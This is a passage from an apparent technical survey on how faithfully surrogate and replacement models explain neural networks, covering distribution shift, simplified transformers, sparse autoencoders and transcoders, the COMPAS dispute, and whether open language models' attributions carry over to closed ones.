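Bends also make the surrogate harder to read. Letting the line fitted to x³ bend at −0.5 and 0.5 raises the best R² between −1 and 1 from 0.84 to 0.99. But the slope is then 0.12 in the middle and 1.66 on either side, so the reader has to take in two slopes and two thresholds for a single feature. With a dozen features and their products, the explanation could become as long as a global surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues state that hinge models are about as interpretable as linear ones, but they did not test this with users. Bends also do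 not settle the choice of neighbourhood, because R² is 0.99 at every width if they move outwards in proportion to h.

Another approach is to make the neighbourhood part of the explanation. Anchors, which LIME's inventors proposed in 2018, are rules with a stated precision, which is the share of inputs covered by the rule that get the same decision as the explained one. For the loan applicant who earns 95 and owes 30, a suitable anchor is "income of at least 90". This rule is short and has a precision of 100%, but it covers only a tenth of applicants.

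Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with perfect precision is informative even about decision trees of unlimited depth. An anchor with 99% precision is not, because the exceptions could be anywhere inside the rule's region, and the next applicant could be one of them. When the inputs can take any value in a range, no finite number of queries to an opaque model can establish that a rule has no exceptions.

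## Why does a surrogate that matches on familiar inputs fail on new ones?

A surrogate that rarely errs on the inputs used to measure its fidelity can err often on the inputs it is later used to explain. The loan tree disagreed with its network on 6% of applicants, all of whom earned at least 90 and owed at least 20. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a district where everyone earns at least 90 and debts are spread as before. Three fifths of applicants there owe at least 20, so the disagreement rises to 60%, although neither model has changed.

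### How far can disagreement grow?

There is a guarantee if the new inputs are not too different from the old ones. Let p(x) be the share of old inputs that equal x, and q(x) the share of new ones. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) gives the condition: the ratio q(x)/p(x) is at most B for every x, so no input is more than B times as common as before. Let d(x) be 1 if the surrogate and the target disagree on x, and 0 if they agree. Then

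new disagreement = Σ q(x)d(x) ≤ B × Σ p(x)d(x) = B × old disagreement

If the old disagreement is 2% and B is 10, the new disagreement is at most 20%. The lender's new branch reaches this limit, because high earners are ten times as common there and the disagreement is ten times as large. The increase is usually smaller because only some of the errors fall on inputs that have become more common.

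A looser condition limits only the average of the squared ratio over the old inputs. This allows a few inputs to become much more common, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If that average is 10, a disagreement of 2% can grow to √(10 × 0.02), or about 45%.

Neither condition covers inputs that never occurred before. Their p(x) is zero, so no B is large enough, and the surrogate could be wrong about every one. The low-income homes in Eshbaugh's test were of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why old data alone can't solve the problem. Two targets can give identical outputs on all old inputs and opposite outputs on all new ones. Fitting to the old data produces the same surrogate for both targets, so the surrogate must disagree with at least one of them on half or more of the new inputs.

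Even when the old and new inputs don't overlap, assumptions about the models can limit how much more the surrogate and target disagree on the new ones. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) describes a measure of the largest change in disagreement between any two models in a family when the inputs change from old to new. If the surrogate and the target both belong to the family, their disagreement can't grow by more than that. For example, two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. But neural networks are so flexible that some pairs would agree on all the old inputs and none of the new ones, so the limit is usually useless for neural networks.

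Unlike someone predicting real outcomes, someone building a surrogate can test it on new inputs without waiting for the true answers. They can run the target model on those inputs and see immediately whether the surrogate still matches, as long as they know which inputs to try.

### Simplified networks for nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested surrogates on inputs that differed from the training data in known ways. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers had to predict the type of each closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers scored only the predictions for closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets.

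Each network had two attention layers. In attention, every position has two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and it receives information mainly from positions whose keys match its query well. The first layer worked out how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the matching bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions:** they kept only the directions that captured most of the variation in the keys and queries, which originally had 32 dimensions.
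- **Clustering:** they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- **One-hot attention:** they gave all the attention to the single best-matching position.

They chose the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention needs no data.

They measured agreement by how often the original and simplified networks made the same prediction and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention patterns. This divergence is related to KL divergence, but it is always finite and doesn't depend on the order in which the models are compared.

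With only four dimensions, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar structures (arrangements of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training with other bracket types). On new structures, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often differed from it. When the simplified layer attended to the wrong position, that position was usually an even number of places too early. Whether the depth is odd or even has a large effect on the keys and queries, so the simplification preserved this information but blurred finer differences in depth.

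On strings nested more than ten levels deep, the original was about 75% accurate. Some simplifications were more accurate than the original and others less. A version with eight dimensions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network separates deep levels along extra directions, which the fit dropped because the training strings were shallower.

One-hot attention did slightly better than the original. At these depths, the original sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket but also gave too much to others, which made the prediction wrong. One-hot attention corrects this mistake by discarding the rest. Someone studying this version would think that the network handled deep nesting better than it did. One-hot attention had closely matched the original in every other test, including on new structures, so matching on one kind of new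 input did not ensure matching on another.

The result for new structures does not clearly show that the surrogate failed because the inputs were unfamiliar. There are about 35 million ways to arrange 16 pairs of brackets, so even a fresh sample from the training distribution consists almost entirely of new structures. Friedman and colleagues report nearly identical results on such a sample and on long new structures, so the four-dimensional network failed on ordinary inputs too. Its near-perfect score came from an unusually easy test, because the familiar structures were much shorter than typical training strings. The results on deeper nesting are better evidence that a surrogate can fail when the inputs really change.

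### Which new inputs cause trouble?

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They then simplified the networks by reducing the dimensions of one attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) at a time. On characters that the original predicted correctly, the simplified networks matched it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. But agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting than those in training, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

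The gap between languages was small for spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and words that had appeared earlier in the function. The worst case was a head that seems to help copy text by finding where the current text appeared earlier and what followed it. Reducing this head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages.

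In another test, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplification caused no visible gap on new combinations with the verb "jump", which had appeared in training only on its own, and a small gap on longer sequences. In earlier research, networks that succeeded with "jump" represented it much like other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs would also work for "jump". A surrogate therefore seems to fail on new inputs mainly when the target's answer depends on something the simplification removed.

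Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects.

### Small variations can matter

A simplification that keeps only the directions with the most variance can remove something the network needs. Suppose one feature moves a network's internal state by 10 in either direction along one axis, and another moves it by 1 along a second axis. The variances are 100 and 1, so keeping only the first axis preserves 99% of the variance. But it also deletes the second feature, even if half of the network's answers depend on it.

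Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that training can produce this kind of imbalance. They trained networks on 32-bit strings to give two answers, an easy one (the value of one bit) and a hard one (the parity of four others). The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

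When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but the hard one no better than chance. The hard answer recovered only when they kept at least four. They also showed that the network used the weaker signal, since moving the internal state along the direction for the hard answer reversed that answer without changing the easy one.

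Rare features also had less variance in the networks' representations, even though the networks computed features present in 10% of examples as accurately as those present in half. A surrogate could lose such a feature with little effect on its average score, then fail on new data where the feature is common.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may explain the bracket results, but they have not shown that it does. The bias is not universal. Some training settings slightly favoured the hard feature, and one kind of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. The researchers expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar weakness, because training them minimises squared error and so favours reproducing whatever varies most.

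The choice of training data matters as well. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) reports that general-purpose sparse autoencoders missed features specific to Russian, chemistry and United Nations debates. A second autoencoder captured these features after being trained on what the first had failed to reproduce. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general ones.

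### Fitting without the training data

The reverse mismatch can occur when researchers train a surrogate on artificial inputs and then use it to explain decisions about real ones. This often happens when the training data are private. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) describe a network that predicted whether credit-card clients in Taiwan would default. They ran the network on 10,000 random inputs and fitted a decision tree to its outputs.

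The tree matched the network on 82.7% of the random inputs but only 25.3% of the real data. It first split clients by whether a payment six months earlier had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000. Nearly all the others reached a single leaf that predicted default, although about 78% of clients did not default. Without the real data, nobody could have known that the 82.7% was misleading. Marton and colleagues found that adding more random inputs did not improve fidelity.

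One remedy is the I-Net, a second neural network that takes the target network's weights as its input and outputs a decision tree. Its developers created many artificial datasets from several families of distributions and trained a network on each. They then adjusted the I-Net until its trees matched these networks on the data each had been trained on. The finished I-Net can produce a tree for a new network without running that network on any inputs.

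Across eight real datasets, the I-Net's trees had an average fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best of three ways of drawing random inputs. The I-Net did best on six, but it was behind the best random method by 12 percentage points on heart disease and 8 on medical insurance.

The I-Net tree matched the credit-card network on 75.8% of clients, but a surrogate that always answered "no default" would have matched it on about 74.7%. The failed tree predicted default for almost everyone and matched the network on 25.3% of clients, so the network must have predicted default for about a quarter of them. Relative to always answering "no default", the I-Net tree's skill is only about 0.04. The method also needs the target's weights, so it can't explain a model that outsiders can only query.

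### Recent tests on language models

*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, recommends testing an explanation on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a related test on circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that preserves the network's behaviour on a task with the rest disabled. They varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one version worked on another.

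In a comparison of 136 pairs of task versions across three language models, the circuit found on each version also worked on the other in 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. One task gave the model a list of which object was in which box, followed by a question about what a particular box contained. A circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model with every part of the circuit disabled.

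In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders before and after rewording sentences. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, roughly 5 to 14 of the 20 features stayed the same, depending on the model and the kind of approximation. This alone does not show that the approximations failed, because rewording can change the target's behavior too. Replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

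Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared the approximations directly with the layers they replaced. They calculated an upper limit on the difference for a range of internal states around each sentence. In GPT-2, an older language model, the gap was larger in later layers. Training one autoencoder to reduce this limit cut it by about 90%, so at least some of the mismatch came from how the autoencoder was fitted.

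*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a different guarantee for models that run on a sparse autoencoder's output. It limits the original model's average prediction error using the autoencoder version's error, the difference between the two, and a penalty for how often a text needs features that did not appear in an earlier calibration sample. For three language models, this limit was below the error of uniform guessing. But the guarantee assumes that new texts come from the same distribution as the test sample, so it does not cover a move to a new subject or language.

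Fitting to more varied inputs can help. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with the box questions and found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone had scored −0.17 on boxes. However, 98% of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, and more than half appeared in the box circuit but not the arithmetic one. The mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms rather than revealing one common to both tasks, and this could not be detected from its high scores.

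## Does giving the same answers mean having the same reasons?

Two models can agree on almost every input while using different information, if the features they use nearly always occur together. Suppose a lender's network refuses everyone who has missed a payment in the past year and approves everyone else. A surrogate has no data on missed payments, but it has data on late fees and refuses everyone who has been charged one. The two models make the following decisions for 1,000 applicants.

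| Missed payment | Late fee | Applicants | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 290 | Refuses | Refuses |
| No | No | 690 | Approves | Approves |
| Yes | No | 10 | Refuses | Approves |
| No | Yes | 10 | Approves | Refuses |

The surrogate has 98% fidelity to the network, but it wrongly attributes refusals to the fee. A refused applicant who relied on this explanation might persuade the bank to cancel the fee and then apply again, but the network would still refuse the application.

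The mistake becomes clear if someone reverses the late-fee entry in every record and changes nothing else. The network's decisions stay the same, but all of the surrogate's decisions flip, so agreement falls from 98% to 2%. Most of the altered records are unrealistic. That can be a fault in the data used to fit a surrogate, but this test needs such records because the two features hardly ever differ in ordinary ones.

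If the surrogate's inputs had included missed payments, fitting would have favoured them, because they give 100% fidelity. The error is therefore most likely when the target uses an input that the surrogate lacks. When several surrogates fit about equally well, someone who wants a model to look fair can pick the one with the most acceptable reasons.

### The dispute over COMPAS

US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the scores from up to 137 variables with a formula that outsiders can't check. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation tested these scores for racial bias in 2016, using records from Broward County, Florida.

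One part of the test was in effect a surrogate. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to predict whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as medium or high risk instead of low. The inputs were race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.61. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, the predicted chance of a higher rating is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black, which is the 45% increase that ProPublica reported. ProPublica wrote in its news story that the test had "isolated the effect of race".

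Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) objected that ProPublica's regression handled age too coarsely in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They plotted COMPAS's raw scores against age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the score is linear in age, so the lowest scores at each age, those of people with no other risk factors, should form a straight line. They formed a curve that was steepest for the young. In the paper's reconstruction of the score for violent crime, an 18-year-old scores about 0.9 higher than a 24-year-old, although ProPublica put both in its youngest age band. Race and age are correlated in these data, so a regression with broad age bands can attribute part of the effect of age to race.

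Rudin and colleagues also argued that an accurate model that uses race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race. To show this, they subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2–3%. For the linear model of the general score, for example, it fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

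Their objection to ProPublica's inference is correct, but it also applies to their own hypothesis. If a model without race is almost as accurate as one with it, that does not show that COMPAS ignores race or factors correlated with it. A sizeable effect can also change the error very little. If half the defendants scored 0.22 higher than the other half for a reason that the other features did not capture, leaving that reason out would raise the error only from 0.562 to 0.573. On the age curve, a defendant in their twenties would score 0.22 higher if they were four years younger.

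Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. They had no data on the survey questions about work and education or about substance abuse. They suspected that the missing answers accounted for a large part of the scores, and reasoned that those answers were highly correlated with race. They also mention a study by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that searched among all the models that closely approximate COMPAS for those that depend most and least on race.

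Some of ProPublica's findings compare COMPAS scores directly with whether defendants reoffended, so they don't depend on the regression or any other surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a higher-risk rating to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Rudin and colleagues don't deny this difference but dispute what it means, replying that a model based only on age would be just as unfair by this standard.

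Northpointe's published formula for the violence score has no term for race, but other inputs might act as substitutes for it. To find out, researchers would have to change one answer on the questionnaire, leave the others alone and run COMPAS again, as in the loan example. ProPublica and its critics couldn't do this because they had only the scores of real defendants.

### Comparing explanations as well as outputs

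When both models can be run freely, there are several ways to compare their reasons. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes two in its catalogue of evaluation methods. The first is to explain the same prediction in both models and count how many of the most important features the explanations share. The second is to compare counterfactuals, small changes to an input that would reverse the decision. In the loan example, the network's counterfactual would remove the missed payment, while the surrogate's would remove the fee.

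A measure called ShapGAP turns the comparison into a single number. It compares the models' SHAP values (each feature's share of a prediction) in three steps:

1. Compute the SHAP values of the target and the surrogate for the same input.
2. Measure the distance between the two lists of values.
3. Average this distance over all inputs.

The distance can be the ordinary straight-line one or the cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the contributions.

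For an applicant with both a missed payment and a late fee, both models predict refusal, coded as 1. The network refuses 30% of applicants, so the SHAP values must add up to 0.7, the difference between 1 and 0.3. SHAP assigns all of it to the missed payment in the network and to the fee in the surrogate. The resulting lists, (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7), have a Euclidean distance of 0.99 and a cosine distance of 1, even though the surrogate's fidelity is 98%.

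However, the result depends on how SHAP treats a missing feature. The calculation above fills it in with values drawn independently of the other feature, but some versions of SHAP draw values that fit the features still present. A late fee then counts as evidence of a missed payment, and SHAP splits the credit almost evenly between the two features for both models. The lists become (0.37, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.37), only 0.05 apart. A low ShapGAP is therefore weak evidence of shared reasons if the SHAP values preserve the correlations that caused the confusion.

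ShapGAP's developers tested it on breast-cancer diagnoses and German credit records, with a random forest as the target. On both datasets, logistic regression matched the forest's labels better than small decision trees did, but its ShapGAP was much larger. Someone choosing a surrogate by ShapGAP instead of fidelity would therefore have picked a tree. The trees had an advantage because a random forest is made of trees.

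### Can an open language model explain a closed one?

Companies that sell access to language models usually keep the weights private. Researchers who want to look inside a model therefore often study an open one, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that the results carry over to the closed one. The open model is then a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to the closed model. *Surrogate Fidelity*, a Meta study by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), measured how far such results carry over.

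They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All are well behind today's leading models. They could not include the GPT-5 and Claude families because the method needs token probabilities, which are not available for those models.

The main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, the researchers computed a model's log-odds:

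log P("true") − log P("false")

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 and "false" 0.05, the log-odds are log 18, or 2.89. The log-odds are positive when "true" is more probable and negative when "false" is.

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and reran the model each time. If deleting a sentence changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30, the log-odds fall to log 2, or 0.69. The difference, 2.20, is the leave-one-out attribution of that sentence. This is a causal test in the same sense as reversing the late-fee entry, because it changes only one part of the input.

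Log-odds can be computed from just two reported probabilities, but they also have a simple meaning inside the model. The log-probability of each token is a weighted sum of the final internal state, minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes that term, so the log-odds measure the state along a single direction. An attribution measures how far a deletion moves the state in that direction.

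Chlenski and colleagues compared each pair of models using r², the square of the correlation between the models' values. Unlike the R² in earlier comparisons, r² does not count a difference in scale as an error. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

| Pairs on BoolQ | r² of predictions | r² of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 pairs | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Open with closed | 0.669 | 0.404 |

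(The closed group includes three large Llama models that the researchers could use only through an outside service.)

In all 55 pairs, the models' attributions agreed less than their predictions did. The r² for attributions ranged from 0.03 to 0.83, and the median was only 0.168 when the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences. Random variation between runs explains little of this disagreement, because it would still allow an r² of at least 0.91. Some of the agreement doesn't depend on what the passage says. The researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the right answer and both models' answers were the same, and the r² was still 0.175. This remaining agreement came from the question, since deleting it moves every model away from its answer.

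Changing the instructions gave a similar result on another dataset. The r² between GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's predictions was 0.84, but when both models received a new system prompt, the r² between the changes in their log-odds was below 0.1.

### Attention agrees, but predicts little

The researchers could look inside five of the models, and they found much closer agreement in attention, with a median r² of 0.904 for average attention to each sentence. But one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variance in another's attributions. Even if two models attend to the same sentences, that does not mean those sentences affect their answers in the same way.

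This is partly because attention can't be negative, while an attribution can count for either answer. When the researchers ignored the direction of each effect, average attention explained about 20% of the variance in its size, and 14% for sentences in the passage, so attention is somewhat related to how much a sentence matters. Deleting a passage sentence also moved different models' internal states by similar amounts (r² = 0.60), but the models agreed much less on how closely that movement lined up with the true–false direction (r² = 0.14).

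### What happens when the right answer is held fixed

Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from how r² works, so only the rest is evidence that models agree on answers more than on reasons. Suppose two models' log-odds average +3 when the right answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false", with unrelated random variation around those values that has a standard deviation of 2. The two models' log-odds are related only through the right answer, but their r² over all questions is (9/13)², or 0.48. Among questions with the same right answer, it is 0. This effect does not raise the r² for attributions, because each attribution is one log-odds value minus another, which cancels the common starting level.

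Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each type of question.

| Questions | r² of predictions | r² of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows for "true", closes for "false", and reverses when both models are correct. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal because they keep only log-odds of one sign, which narrows the range and lowers the correlation between predictions. But the table still undermines the simple reading that models share answers and not reasons. The figure for attributions stays between about 0.43 and 0.56, and in the typical pair, one model's attributions leave around half of the variation in the other's unexplained.

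An open model is also a good guide on some questions, which the median doesn't show. For each question, the researchers measured how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the third of questions where it depended most, the same sentence had the most influence on both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. Chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these questions.

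Qwen answered "true" in most of the favourable cases, probably because a single sentence in the passage often states what makes that answer correct. A "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which no deletion can show. Qwen was also of little use for explaining other models' mistakes. In the same favourable third, when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two had the same top sentence only 40–49% of the time.

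### Cheap explanations for expensive models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. In their tests, LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only a model's outputs, required 1,000 variants of each input, so explaining 50 long prompts for GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. To reduce this cost, they ran the explanation method on a small, cheap model and used the result to explain the expensive one. They tested this on twelve models and three main tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering multiple-choice questions and giving short factual answers.

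Two screening steps decide when to trust the cheap model:

1. **Once per task:** take up to 50 inputs on which both models give the same answer, and explain each with both models. The cheap model passes if its explanations are, with 95% confidence, at least 90% as faithful to the expensive model as the expensive model's own.
2. **For each new input:** check that the two models give the same answer. If they don't, pay for an explanation from the expensive model.

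The second check makes a large difference on hard questions. For high-school chemistry, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B had 59% fidelity to GPT-4o across all questions and 73% across those where the two models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations scored 80%.

With screening, explanations from cheap models had over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own, at 9.5% of the cost. Screening rejects models below 90%, so this result mainly shows that the screening works and that some cheap models pass it. The cost figure matches the study's results for small models run on the user's own hardware, which the study counts as free. When the user pays for access to the cheap models, the average cost is about 13%.

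### How both results can hold

Liu and colleagues define fidelity as how often an explanation predicts the target's answer on altered inputs, while Chlenski and colleagues compare how much each sentence changes the log-odds. An explanation can score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second.

Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "moving" and "funny". Each word is 1 if present and 0 if deleted, and two models compute these log-odds for a positive review:

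- Expensive model: 3 × superb + 2 × moving + 2 × funny − 3.5
- Cheap model: 2 × superb + 2 × moving + 3 × funny − 3.5

Both models answer "positive" whenever at least two of the three words remain, and the surrogate's formula predicts the original model's answers perfectly on all eight possible variants. But the words' attributions are 3, 2 and 2 in one model and 2, 2 and 3 in the other, so a user who relied on the surrogate to find the most important word would get the wrong one. The correlation between the two sets of attributions is −0.5, which gives an r² of only 0.25.

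Some of the difference also comes from which models and inputs each study includes. Liu and colleagues keep only the cheap models that pass a test and only the inputs on which the two models agree, while the Meta medians include weak models and inputs on which the models disagree. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, the median r² for attributions rose from 0.451 to 0.586. This suggests that keeping only inputs on which the models agree makes their attributions more similar, though 0.586 is still far from a close match.

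Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the task. Liu and colleagues used the explanations to shorten prompts for GPT-4o by deleting the least important examples while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random deletion removed 46% of the examples, deletion based on the surrogate's explanations removed 55%, and deletion based on GPT-4o's own explanations removed 60%. Liu and colleagues report that the surrogate's explanations achieved 91% of the performance of GPT-4o's, but random deletion already achieves most of that. The surrogate's explanations improved on random deletion by about two thirds as much as GPT-4o's did.

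The cheap explanations did better at finding harmful examples that the researchers had planted in prompts. On film reviews, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.0% after removing the examples flagged by the cheap explanations, 94.2% after removing those flagged by its own explanations, and 87.1% after removing examples at random.

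## How well do replacement models built from a network's own parts match it?

Researchers who have a network's weights can approximate it one layer at a time instead of imitating only its outputs. This leaves fewer ways for the surrogate to be wrong, because each layer does less computation than the whole network and there are more values to fit. For example, Qwen-3 0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, has 28 layers, and the MLP in each adds 1,024 numbers to the residual stream at every position. Surrogates of the MLP layers therefore have 28,672 numbers to match at each position, while a surrogate of the whole model might have only one predicted token. Researchers can also see which layers fit poorly.

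The units of an MLP layer, called neurons, often mix several concepts, so researchers train an approximation of the layer with far more units, called features. Only a few features are active at once.

### From autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reads a network's internal state at one point and tries to reproduce that same state. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a state x, the autoencoder computes the features' activations z and then a reconstruction x̂:

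z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constants. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the reconstruction adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the activations. Suppose the state is (3, 1), with one feature writing only to the first number and another only to the second. Ignoring the constants, the best activations are 3 − λ/2 and 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.5, they are 2.75 and 0.75. With λ at 2, they are 2 and 0, so the weaker signal has disappeared and the stronger one has shrunk by a third. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

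A transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the same kind of encoder and decoder with the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. An autoencoder describes a state but not the calculation that produced it, whereas a transcoder can do the layer's calculation in its place. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the text, multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights. The same trick works for the effect of each token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2, the tokens with the largest fixed numbers included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames before anyone had looked at a text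 that activated it.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ adds up the contributions of all features up to that point:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, for k from 1 to ℓ

Here a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k. Ameisen and colleagues trained all the layers together, minimising the sum of their squared errors plus a penalty for each feature of

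λ tanh(c × size of the feature's output weights × its activation)

where c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The design needs a separate set of output weights for every pair of layers, which makes 153 sets for the 17 MLP layers of Anthropic's 18-layer test model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put the cost for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, at about 3,844 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor.

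### Replacing every MLP layer

A full replacement model runs the original's attention layers but takes every MLP output from the transcoder. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

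The test included only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the confident predictions makes the test harder, and leaving out the model's mistakes probably makes it easier, so 50% is not the rate of agreement on ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

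Because a model that differs from the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining it, Ameisen and colleagues study single prompts with a local replacement model. They build it in four steps:

1. Run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales its internal states.
2. Run the transcoder on the original's internal states and subtract its predictions from the true MLP outputs, at every layer and position.
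3. Freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
4. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and add the differences from step 2 back in as constants, called error terms.

The local model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence of fidelity. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match exactly, because its error terms would be the complete MLP outputs.

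Measuring how much of the output depends on the error terms is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues do this with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to the important features and outputs that comes from other features or the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the tokens.

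| Representative graph | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two methods have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because losses compound at each step along a path. In another pair of graphs, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If 80% of the input is accounted for at each of 2.3 steps, about 60% is traceable from end to end. If 78% is accounted for at each of 3.7 steps, about 40% is traceable. Both estimates are close to the reported replacement scores.

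Error terms can also account for so much of the activity that researchers can't trace a behavior to its cause. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. They think the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training data.

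### How 98.2% and 10% can describe the same autoencoder

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream at one layer, five sixths of the way through the network. They then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real state and measured the loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the actual next token.

The usual way to report the result is the "loss recovered" score. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

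(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

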